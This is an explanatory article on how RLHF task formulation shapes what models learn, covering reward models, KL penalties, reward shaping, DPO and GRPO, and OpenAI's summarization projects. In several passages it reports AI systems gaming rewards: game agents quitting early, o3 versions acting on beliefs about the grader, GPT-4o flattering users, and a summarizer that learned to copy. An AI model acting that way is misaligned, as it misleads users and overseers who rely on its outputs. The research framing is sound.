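# How task formulation in reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes what a model learns to optimise

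## How RLHF turns writing into a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that score well by human judgment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Somebody has to write the rule that assigns the rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early because this avoided a loss of points. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with people's judgments of what the system did.

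RLHF grew out of two independent proposals in 2011 to infer an agent's objective from comparisons between its behaviours. Researchers later applied it to Atari games and then to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later training into imitation of example answers, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

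A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement, a designer has to decide where one attempt at the task begins and ends, which part of the text the reward belongs to, how to score the text, and what to tell the model about the task. These decisions make up the task formulation, and the instruction to "learn from human preferences" doesn't specify any of them. A summarizer that OpenAI built in 2020 is a good worked example because *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) documents these choices in detail.

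### From a Reddit post to a trained summarizer

Their material came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In one such post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He met the woman at a festival a few days ago, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim. He is nervous and wants to know what to bring and what to do there.

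Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A model that can already continue any text is given posts like this one and adjusted to make the human-written summary more probable, token by token. For the beach post, the resulting model of 6.7 billion parameters wrote that the author is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asked what to bring and do. This summary is passable but omits that it is his first date. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation is inherently limited because it does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking a different synonym, and because it pulls the model towards people's bad summaries as well as their good ones.

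Next come the human comparisons. A labeler (a person paid to judge outputs) sees a post with two summaries and picks the better one. OpenAI had its labelers first write down what they took each summary to mean, before they had seen the post, because a reader who knows the story fills in a vague summary without noticing. The published dataset holds about 65,000 comparisons. Suppose that one labeler compares the summary above with another that mentions the first date, the bicycle ride and the nerves, and prefers the second. (The second is in fact what OpenAI's finished model wrote for this post.)

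The comparisons then train a reward model, which starts as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the post, r(x, preferred) is the reward model's score for the summary the labeler chose, and r(x, rejected) is its score for the other. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the difference between the scores can be used as an estimated probability that a person would choose the preferred summary. If the fuller beach summary scores 1 and its rival scores 0, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Only the difference affects the loss, so the comparisons don't determine which score counts as zero. Stiennon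 and colleagues set the zero point afterwards by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, meaning the language model in training, begins as another copy of the supervised model. It writes a summary and receives a reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

In this formula, y is the summary that the policy wrote, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy assigns to y given the post x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the supervised model from before reinforcement learning began. β sets how heavily the formula penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model.

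The second part of the formula is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. OpenAI set β at 0.05. The larger model finished with an average log ratio of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7. This is considerable, because a gap of 0.7 between two summaries on the reward model's scale corresponds to people choosing the higher-scoring one about two times in three.

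The reward is a single number for the whole summary, but the model picks tokens one by one, so training has to turn that number into an update for each token. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. For each token in the summary, the algorithm computes the change to the model's weights that would make that token more likely in that position, and multiplies it by the token's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The expectation comes from a separate network, the value function, which predicts at every point in the summary how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 0.4 after the first few words and 0.6 once the bicycle ride appears, the tokens about the ride get an advantage of roughly 0.2. OpenAI's estimate also counted later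 changes in the prediction, with less weight the further away they were. PPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion in the desired direction since the policy generated the batch, which keeps a single lucky summary from changing the model too much.

Other algorithms assign credit more coarsely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Lambert describes as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, has no value function. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average and assigns the same advantage to every token in that answer.

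### The four choices

An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up rewards and credits them to the choices made in it. For the summarizer, each summary is one episode. It starts when the policy receives the post and ends when the policy produces the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its output. The main training runs went through a million episodes. As Lambert notes of standard RLHF generally, what the model writes has no influence on which prompt comes next, whereas a move in a game changes the board for the next move. The total reward also excludes anything that happens after the summary, such as a reader acting on it. A designer could instead let an episode span a whole conversation, so that a reply could earn credit for what the user said afterwards.

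Reward placement is where in the episode the reward arrives. The reward model in the 2020 project scored only complete summaries. In the usual PPO set-up, that score is assigned to the final token, while each token has its own small share of the KL penalty. The effect of placement depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 1, so the final score counted in full for every token, and the objective is the same whether one treats the tokens as separate actions or the whole summary as a single action. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final score of a 48-token summary would shrink to about 62 percent of its value as seen from the first token, so a positive score would be worth more on a shorter summary.

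The scores came from a model trained on pairwise comparisons, which labelers made using guidance from OpenAI. The guidance listed six qualities, with essence, clarity and accuracy near the top and style at the bottom, and OpenAI told labelers there was no fixed rule for trading one off against another. The team could instead have used an automatic measure such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, or asked for marks out of seven. Each of these methods would have given the same beach summary a different score.

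The policy in this project received almost no instructions. Its input was the forum's name, the title, the post and the label "TL;DR:", with no request to be accurate and no mention that anyone would judge the summary. The labelers had written guidance, a shared chat room and occasional video calls, but all of that reached the policy only as a score at the end of each summary. With models that follow written instructions, designers can also describe the task in words, though the description and the score may conflict.

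### Wanted, rewarded, pursued

Saying that RLHF trains a model "to write good summaries" can mean several things. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", where "our" referred to the researchers. Labelers stood in for the researchers. On a subset of comparisons that both groups judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so even the researchers' own standard was somewhat imprecise.

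The objective is to maximise R(x, y), a learned estimate of labelers' choices minus a penalty for drift. A summary can score well on R and still be poor. When the team optimised the policy hard enough against an early reward model, its summaries got worse by human judgment, an effect known as over-optimisation.

The calculations used in training are not enough to establish what the trained model will pursue in new situations. In this set-up, the score never appears in the text the model reads. It sets the direction and size of the changes to the model's weights. Training leaves the model with whatever tendencies happened to produce high-scoring summaries of the training posts, and several different tendencies may produce such summaries.

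A small experiment shows how this can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world to collect apples, worth one point each, while avoiding monsters that chased them and took a point at every collision. Agents could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and were then tested for 200 steps. They often destroyed all the monsters during the test but kept gathering shields instead of focusing on apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not do this. In the short episodes, "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" had both scored well, so training did little to favour one over the other.

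Shah and colleagues deliberately use "goal" in a weak sense. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, without claiming that the network represents or desires the goal. "Pursue" has the same sense here. They also require that the model still has the abilities needed for the intended task in the new setting, which excludes a model that simply breaks down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "goal misspecification" for a gap between what people want and what the objective rewards, and "goal misgeneralization" for a learned goal that looks right in training but turns out wrong in deployment. A system can have both problems.

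Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo any, so they might also learn to act on their beliefs about what the grader (whatever assigns the score) will approve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions, and so earns the same reward, for as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling the two apart requires cases where the grader's approval and the developers' intentions conflict. The team created such cases by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and checking whether their behaviour followed those beliefs. In versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, it often did, and increasingly so as the run went on.

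### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can settle whether two formulations reward the same behaviour, for every case that meets its assumptions. It is usually little help in predicting which of many high-scoring behaviours a particular network will learn from a limited number of noisy samples. For example, the behaviour that earned the grid-world agents the most reward over 200 steps also did well over 25, but many agents still learned something else.

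Reports on whole projects, by contrast, show what happened with real labelers and models of a useful size, but each project changes many things at once. Compared with OpenAI's earlier work on the same problem, the 2020 summarization project used much larger models, collected comparisons in big batches, supervised labelers more closely, and used a separate network for the value function. If the later summaries are better, we can't tell from the reports alone how much each change contributed.

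The best evidence that a particular choice caused a particular difference is an experiment that changes only that choice. The short-episode agents differed from the others only in the length of their training episodes, so the surplus shields can be attributed to that length. But the results of such experiments don't necessarily generalise. An effect in a grid world may be absent in a language model, and an effect in one language model may depend on its size, its data or the value of β.

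Observing a deployed model shows how it behaves with real users, in situations that no test anticipated. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible and comes from people who knew the training run from the inside, but confirming it would require a second version of the update, trained the same way except for the feedback.

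## What theory says a change of formulation can and cannot do

A designer can describe the same training problem in several ways, and some of the differences are only notational. For example, a summariser can be described as making a single decision, the whole summary, and receiving a single reward, which is a contextual bandit. It can also be described as making a decision at every token, which is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an agent in some state takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action adds one token.

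Standard RLHF mixes the bandit and token-level formulations. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that the reward model learns to score whole answers, while PPO's value function and updates work token by token. Despite this difference, the two formulations give exactly the same objective under certain conditions.

### One action or many

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the log ratio in the KL penalty splits into one term per token:

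log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σₜ log[π(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)]

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and sₜ is the state just before it. PPO can therefore apply the penalty token by token, as *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes. For a three-token answer with a final score of 1, log ratios of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, and β = 0.05, the token rewards are −0.02, 0.005 and 0.975, which add up to 0.96. The whole-answer formula also gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.96.

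Any token-by-token policy assigns a probability to every whole answer, and any distribution over whole answers can be factored into token probabilities. The token-level and whole-answer formulations therefore cover the same policies and assign each the same expected total reward, so the same policy is best under both.

This depends on a discount factor of 1 and on training that credits each token with everything that follows, including later KL terms. Some implementations leave the KL penalty out of the reward and add it to the loss as a separate term for each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the resulting updates. A whole-answer penalty penalises a token for all the divergence after it, while the token-level loss penalises it only for its own. For example, if an ordinary opening phrase tends to lead into wording that the reference model would almost never produce, the whole-answer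 penalty discourages the opening, while the token-level loss discourages only the odd wording.

Training often updates the policy several times on the same batch of answers, so the policy being updated is no longer the one that generated them. An exact correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the whole answer's new probability to its old one. These ratios vary so much that most algorithms weight each token by its own ratio instead. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this is a first-order approximation, accurate only while the two policies stay close. If every token of a 48-token summary has become 0.1 percent more likely, the whole-answer ratio is 1.05 and each token's ratio is 1.001. If every token has become 1 percent more likely, the ratios are 1.61 and 1.01. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) gives an upper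 bound on the resulting error in the update that is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the tokens' absolute log ratios. The bound is about twelve times as large in the second case as in the first.

Zheng and colleagues identify a second source of mismatch, which is that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, a basic policy-gradient method with a correction for such mismatches was the most stable when each batch was used for one update. Reusing batches required extra measures to keep the policies close. So although the equivalence holds for the objective, the usual algorithms follow it only approximately.

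### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)])

To find the maximum, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z. Put that into the objective and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

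β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second contains the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique optimum. Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so people usually leave it out and write π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a dull summary, with reward 0, a probability of 0.8 and a good summary, with reward 1, a probability of 0.2. With β = 0.5, the dull summary's weight is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, and the good one's is 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The optimal policy still writes the dull summary about a third of the time because it is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

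Doubling both rewards changes the probabilities to 0.07 and 0.93. Halving β has the same effect, since only r/β appears in the formula. Adding a constant to both rewards has no effect, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. Human comparisons do not determine the reward model's zero point, but this does no harm here. The scale does matter, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept it consistent by normalising the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

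OpenAI used a β of 0.05 in 2020. At that setting, a one-point lead would multiply an answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so an optimal policy would favour the higher-scoring answer much more strongly than in the example.

### Rewards along the way

A learner that gets only a single score at the end has little information about which steps helped, so designers are often tempted to add smaller rewards along the way. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the danger with a bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, and a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move towards the goal then earns 2 points and a move away loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv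 and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it went round in circles near the start.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this reward to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

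γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, then going forward earns an extra 3 and going back loses it again. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever the potentials are. The proof comes down to cancellation. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the extra rewards add up to

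γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The policy has no control over the first state. If the final state's potential is 0, every course of action therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, stays the same.

For a summarizer, the potential might measure how many important facts the text has covered so far. In the beach summary, it might rise from 0 to 0.3 when the text mentions the bicycle ride and to 0.5 when it mentions the nerves. With a discount factor of 1, those mentions earn rewards of 0.3 and 0.2, and the end-of-sequence token must then receive −0.5 to cancel them. If the designer leaves out that final penalty, the summary keeps a bonus of 0.5 for coverage. Rewarding coverage may be sensible, but it changes the objective.

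Such an omission can happen by accident when a time limit cuts an episode short. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the leftover term then depends on the state the agent ends in, and therefore on its policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops restores the guarantee. But if the only real reward lies at a goal, all episodes that miss the goal then receive the same total, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and adopts a form of shaping that does not set the final potential to zero.

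Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the problem, any change of reward other than shaping or a positive linear rescaling may make some worse policy optimal. With a language model, each partial text can arise in only one way, so no loops are possible. If the discount factor is 1, extra token rewards are therefore harmless when they add up to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe shaping as "moving reward in time", which fits this case well. They also list positive rescaling among the changes that preserve the optimum. That holds for plain reward maximisation, but with a KL penalty, β would have to be multiplied by the same factor as the reward.

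Shaping can still make a large difference to learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting from different estimates of how good each action is, so good potentials help in the same way as good initial estimates. The classical guarantee also requires the potentials to stay fixed, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the guidance in modern systems often changes during training.

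### Every language model is optimal for something

Rafailov and colleagues used shaping to explain direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the rearranged formula above, r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels the unknown β log Z, so the policy's own log ratios can replace the scores in the reward model's loss.

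The original derivation of DPO treated the whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues redid it token by token and obtained, for the optimal policy,

β log[π*(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

V*(s) is the highest total reward, after the KL penalty, that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The right-hand side is the token's reward plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. So the log ratios of an optimal policy can serve as token rewards, giving the same optimal policy and the same predicted human preferences as the original rewards. Their theorem shows that this form can represent any token-level reward, up to this equivalence.

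The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula applied to the sum of an answer's token rewards, that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that a finished answer has a value of zero. Comparisons of complete answers reveal only differences between totals, so we cannot infer from them which tokens earned the reward. The log ratios are one consistent way of dividing the reward among the tokens.

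Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, with feedback only on whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about an entry-level job offer at $38,000 and changed it to mention $250,000 and a management position. The trained model's log ratios identified the false words, while the values for the other words changed little. But this was a qualitative check on a few examples, and a theorem about optimal policies doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will assign credit well.

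They also proved a one-to-one match between token rewards and the optimal estimates of future reward, and concluded that any language model is optimal for some reward function. This is true even of a network with random weights, whose matching reward function would be arbitrary and happen to favour its random output. Being optimal for some reward is therefore no evidence that a trained summarizer pursues anything, even in Shah and colleagues' weak sense.

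### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the token-level description, as developers of reasoning models use it, reduces to a bandit problem because of two assumptions. The first is that the state is only a record of the model's own past tokens, so the environment adds no new information. The second is that all tokens in an answer share equally in its advantage, so GRPO does not identify which tokens mattered.

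They then simplify GRPO for a program that gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. They remove the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect on performance, and assume that the policy has moved too little for the algorithm's limit on updates to apply. The remaining calculation makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong answer less likely. Samineni and colleagues identify this as filtered supervised fine-tuning: the model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training imitates the good ones and pushes away from the bad ones. (GRPO's division of the loss by answer length survives the simplification and has effects of its own.)

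The two methods have the same form but use different weights. If one answer in five is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2 and each of the others −0.5, whereas the filtered method gives correct and wrong answers equal weight. The weighting made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 82.4 percent with GRPO, 81.9 with PPO and 83.7 with filtered fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B scored 92.1, 91.8 and 91.5 with the same three methods. The gap was sometimes larger. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, started at 40.8 percent and scored 34.0 after GRPO and 49.4 after the filtered method.

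The derivation is useful because it shows how little of GRPO's token-level machinery matters when the only feedback is right or wrong. The title claims more than this, but policy-gradient methods also sample answers from the current policy and adjust their probabilities according to how well they did. One could equally conclude that filtered fine-tuning with negative examples is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The argument doesn't cover PPO, whose value function can give different tokens different advantages.

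### Changes that move the optimum

Discounting is the simplest way to break the equivalence. At a factor of 0.99 per token, a 24-token summary keeps 79 percent of its final score and a 48-token summary keeps 62 percent. If we ignore the KL penalty, a 48-token summary with a score of 1 is worth 0.62, and a 24-token summary with a score of 0.85 is worth 0.67. The best policy therefore writes the short summary, even though the reward model gives the long one a higher score.

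The zero point, which was harmless before, now matters too. Subtracting 1 from both scores leaves every predicted human preference unchanged, but the long summary is now worth 0 and the short one −0.12, so the long one ranks higher. With negative scores, discounting favours long answers because it shrinks a penalty that comes later. Rafailov and colleagues note that RLHF typically avoids a discount factor below 1, and Ziegler and colleagues set theirs to 1.

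Changing where an episode ends can reverse which output training favours, even if the individual rewards stay the same. Suppose a model writes an outline and later writes an essay from it. Outline A earns 0.6 and leads to an essay that earns 0.2. Outline B earns 0.5 and leads to an essay that earns 0.9. If the outline and the essay are separate episodes, only the outline's own reward counts towards the choice of outline, so training favours A. If one episode covers both, A totals 0.8 and B totals 1.4, so training favours B.

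Treating the steps as separate episodes is equivalent to setting the discount factor between them to 0. B overtakes A once the factor exceeds 1/7, so in this example B would still be preferred under fairly heavy discounting. A designer who wants short episodes could add an estimate of the later essay's reward to the outline's score. This would restore the preference for B if the estimates were accurate, but the grader would have to predict the essay's quality from an outline. The same network may write both texts, in which case training on essays could change how it writes outlines. The calculation of which draft the objective favours does not include such side effects.

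Rescaling the scores can change which policy reinforcement learning favours, even when it preserves their order. Such a change, like squaring scores between 0 and 1, doesn't affect best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a grader keeps the one with the highest score. But reinforcement learning maximises the average score, and rescaling can change which policy has the highest average. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question. A cautious reply always scores 0.6, while a confident guess scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with equal chances. The cautious reply has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. After squaring, its average falls to 0.36 while the guess's stays at 0.5, so the best policy is now to guess. On either scale, best-of-N would pick a correct guess over a cautious reply, and a cautious reply over a wrong guess.

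The reversal depends on the uncertainty. If every answer had a fixed score that the policy could learn, and there were no KL penalty, the top-scoring answer would be optimal on any scale that kept the order. With a KL penalty, the scale matters even when nothing is uncertain. In the earlier example, doubling the rewards raised the probability of the good summary from 0.65 to 0.93.

### Between the optimum and the trained model

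All of these results are about the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in one case, where a program that scored how positive a text sounded replaced the human labelers. They estimated the optimal policy's reward directly, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, as in their main experiments, their small model (124 million parameters) was still significantly below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only for policies fairly close to the reference model, because further away the best answers are so rare in the reference model's output that sampling becomes impractical.

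Training has a similar difficulty with rare answers. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a billion, and that answer scores one point more than every other, the optimal policy with β at 0.05 would write it about a third of the time. But a run of a million episodes would probably never produce it, unless training on similar answers had first made it more likely. Two starting models trained on the same objective can therefore end up behaving very differently, even where the formula predicts similar optima.

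Formulations that share an optimum may also differ in how hard that optimum is to find. Zhong and colleagues compared an idealised learner that receives only a total score for each answer with one that receives a reward for every token. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and answers six tokens long, the learner with only total scores may have to try all one million possible answers. The learner with token rewards needs at most about a thousand attempts if the rewards are the log probabilities of an expert model and that model gives some answer a probability of at least 1 in 100. Real training starts from a capable model and has noisier rewards, so these numbers don't transfer, and experiments are needed to show whether token rewards help in practice.

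The value function also introduces errors. Zheng and colleagues left value functions out of their analysis because they found reliable ones hard to obtain. In the 2020 summarization project, advantages were estimated with a setting of 0.95, which made each change in the predicted reward count 5 percent less for every token further back. This does no harm if the value function is accurate, because its prediction changes as soon as a good or bad phrase appears and the nearby tokens get the credit. If the prediction stays the same until the final score arrives, the first token of a 48-token summary receives only about 9 percent of the difference between the score and the prediction. Training then behaves roughly as if the score were discounted by 5 percent per token, although the objective contains no discount.

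Getting closer to the optimum can also lead to over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step to find answers with a higher overall probability under the policy. Their equations imply that, for an optimal policy, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five partial texts made their DPO summarizer win 10 to 15 percent more of its comparisons with human-preferred summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries grew much longer and won less often.

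## Two summarization projects, in 2019 and 2020

OpenAI twice used human feedback to train language models to write summaries, about a year apart. The first project, in 2019, produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the source text. The second produced the summarizer that wrote about the bicycle ride to the beach. Both projects are now dated. The 2019 model had 774 million parameters, the larger feedback-trained model of 2020 had 6.7 billion, and neither project tried to build an assistant that follows written instructions. They remain useful case reports because the researchers published their labelers' instructions, many random samples and an account of what went wrong.

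Both projects treated each summary as one episode and scored it once, at the end. They differed mainly in how people judged the summaries, how long a summary could be, and which model they started training from.

### The 2019 set-up

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, which had been trained to continue web pages but not specifically to summarize. Each prompt was a Reddit post or a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail, cut to 500 tokens and followed by "TL;DR:". The model then generated up to 75 tokens.

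Labelers working through the company Scale AI saw the text with four summaries and picked the best one. Offering four got more use out of each reading of the post. (The team had first asked for marks from 1 to 10, but gave that up.) The main model for each kind of text used 60,000 of these choices. For each choice, the reward model's loss was

loss = −log [exp(r(x, chosen)) / Σ exp(r(x, y))]

where the sum runs over all four summaries. With only two summaries, this is the same as the logistic loss that OpenAI used in 2020. If the chosen summary scores 1 and the other three score 0, the reward model's estimate of the chance of that choice is 2.72/5.72, or 48 percent.

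The written instructions for Reddit posts had only four points: a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information that isn't in the text. Labelers of news articles also had to watch for quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. Neither set of instructions mentioned copying. Besides the written instructions, the labelers learned from about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.

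A summary also had to contain a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and the software cut the summary off at that break. A summary without one received a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. On the team's normalised scale, −1 was one standard deviation below GPT-2's average. The rule gave labelers texts that stopped at a natural point. It also ruled out short summaries, because even an excellent 20-token sentence would have scored −1.

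Labelers received the policy's newest summaries throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing collection of labels so that its scores would stay meaningful as the policy changed. Labelers therefore had to answer within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Scale AI tested its freelancers with questions on which a few trusted labelers had agreed, but the reward model might already have learned from a freelancer's answers by the time that person failed.

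### A model that copied

The researchers counted how many sentences in the summaries also appeared in the source text. They also read each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, and counted how many contained only statements that the source supported.

| Summaries written by | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
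| People (reference summaries) | 1% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-2 before further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Feedback model, started from GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Feedback model, started from the supervised model | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

One of the Reddit posts is by a musician who admires the singer Emma Blackery. Its human-written summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The post opens by explaining that it was originally going to be a YouTube comment. The feedback model that started from GPT-2 left this out and copied the next few sentences almost word for word. The feedback model that started from the supervised model used more of its own words, but added that the musician wants to listen to her music all the time, although the musician can only take a few songs at once.

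The main feedback model typically left out uninformative openings. It began its summary with the source's first three words for 28 percent of Reddit posts and 78 percent of news articles, but these rates fell to 0.2 and 1.4 percent when a post began with a word like "hi" or "okay", or an article with a label such as "Winner:". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but noted that GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any feedback, so training with the reward model may have taught the feedback model only to copy.

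Labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. They also preferred them to summaries from the feedback model that had started from the supervised model, by 80 to 20 on Reddit and 74 to 26 on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source, a baseline that required no learning, to the copying model's summaries for 55 percent of Reddit posts and 60 percent of news articles.

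The researchers disagreed with their labelers about the human-written summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. These preference figures are also noisy. On Reddit, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time.

### Why labelers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before this training. The copied sentences were usually true, so labelers chose them, and training made copying more likely. The accuracy counts fit this explanation well, because a labeler who cared only about truth would have preferred the copying model to the others in the table without checking whether it copied.

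Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles. Accuracy can't explain this preference if the human summaries were as accurate as the researchers thought. So the researchers suggested a second explanation, that labelers were checking whether a summary copied the source. Finding a sentence in the source is much quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is fair, and OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it".

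The agreement figures for Reddit give this some support. When choosing the best of four summaries, where guessing would give 25 percent agreement, two labelers made the same choice 46 percent of the time and two researchers 61 percent, but a labeler and a researcher only 38 percent. This suggests that the labelers shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the margins of error are too wide to be sure. The quality checks may have missed such a difference because they mostly tested whether freelancers agreed with Scale AI's trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers favoured copied sentences, freelancers who did the same would have passed.

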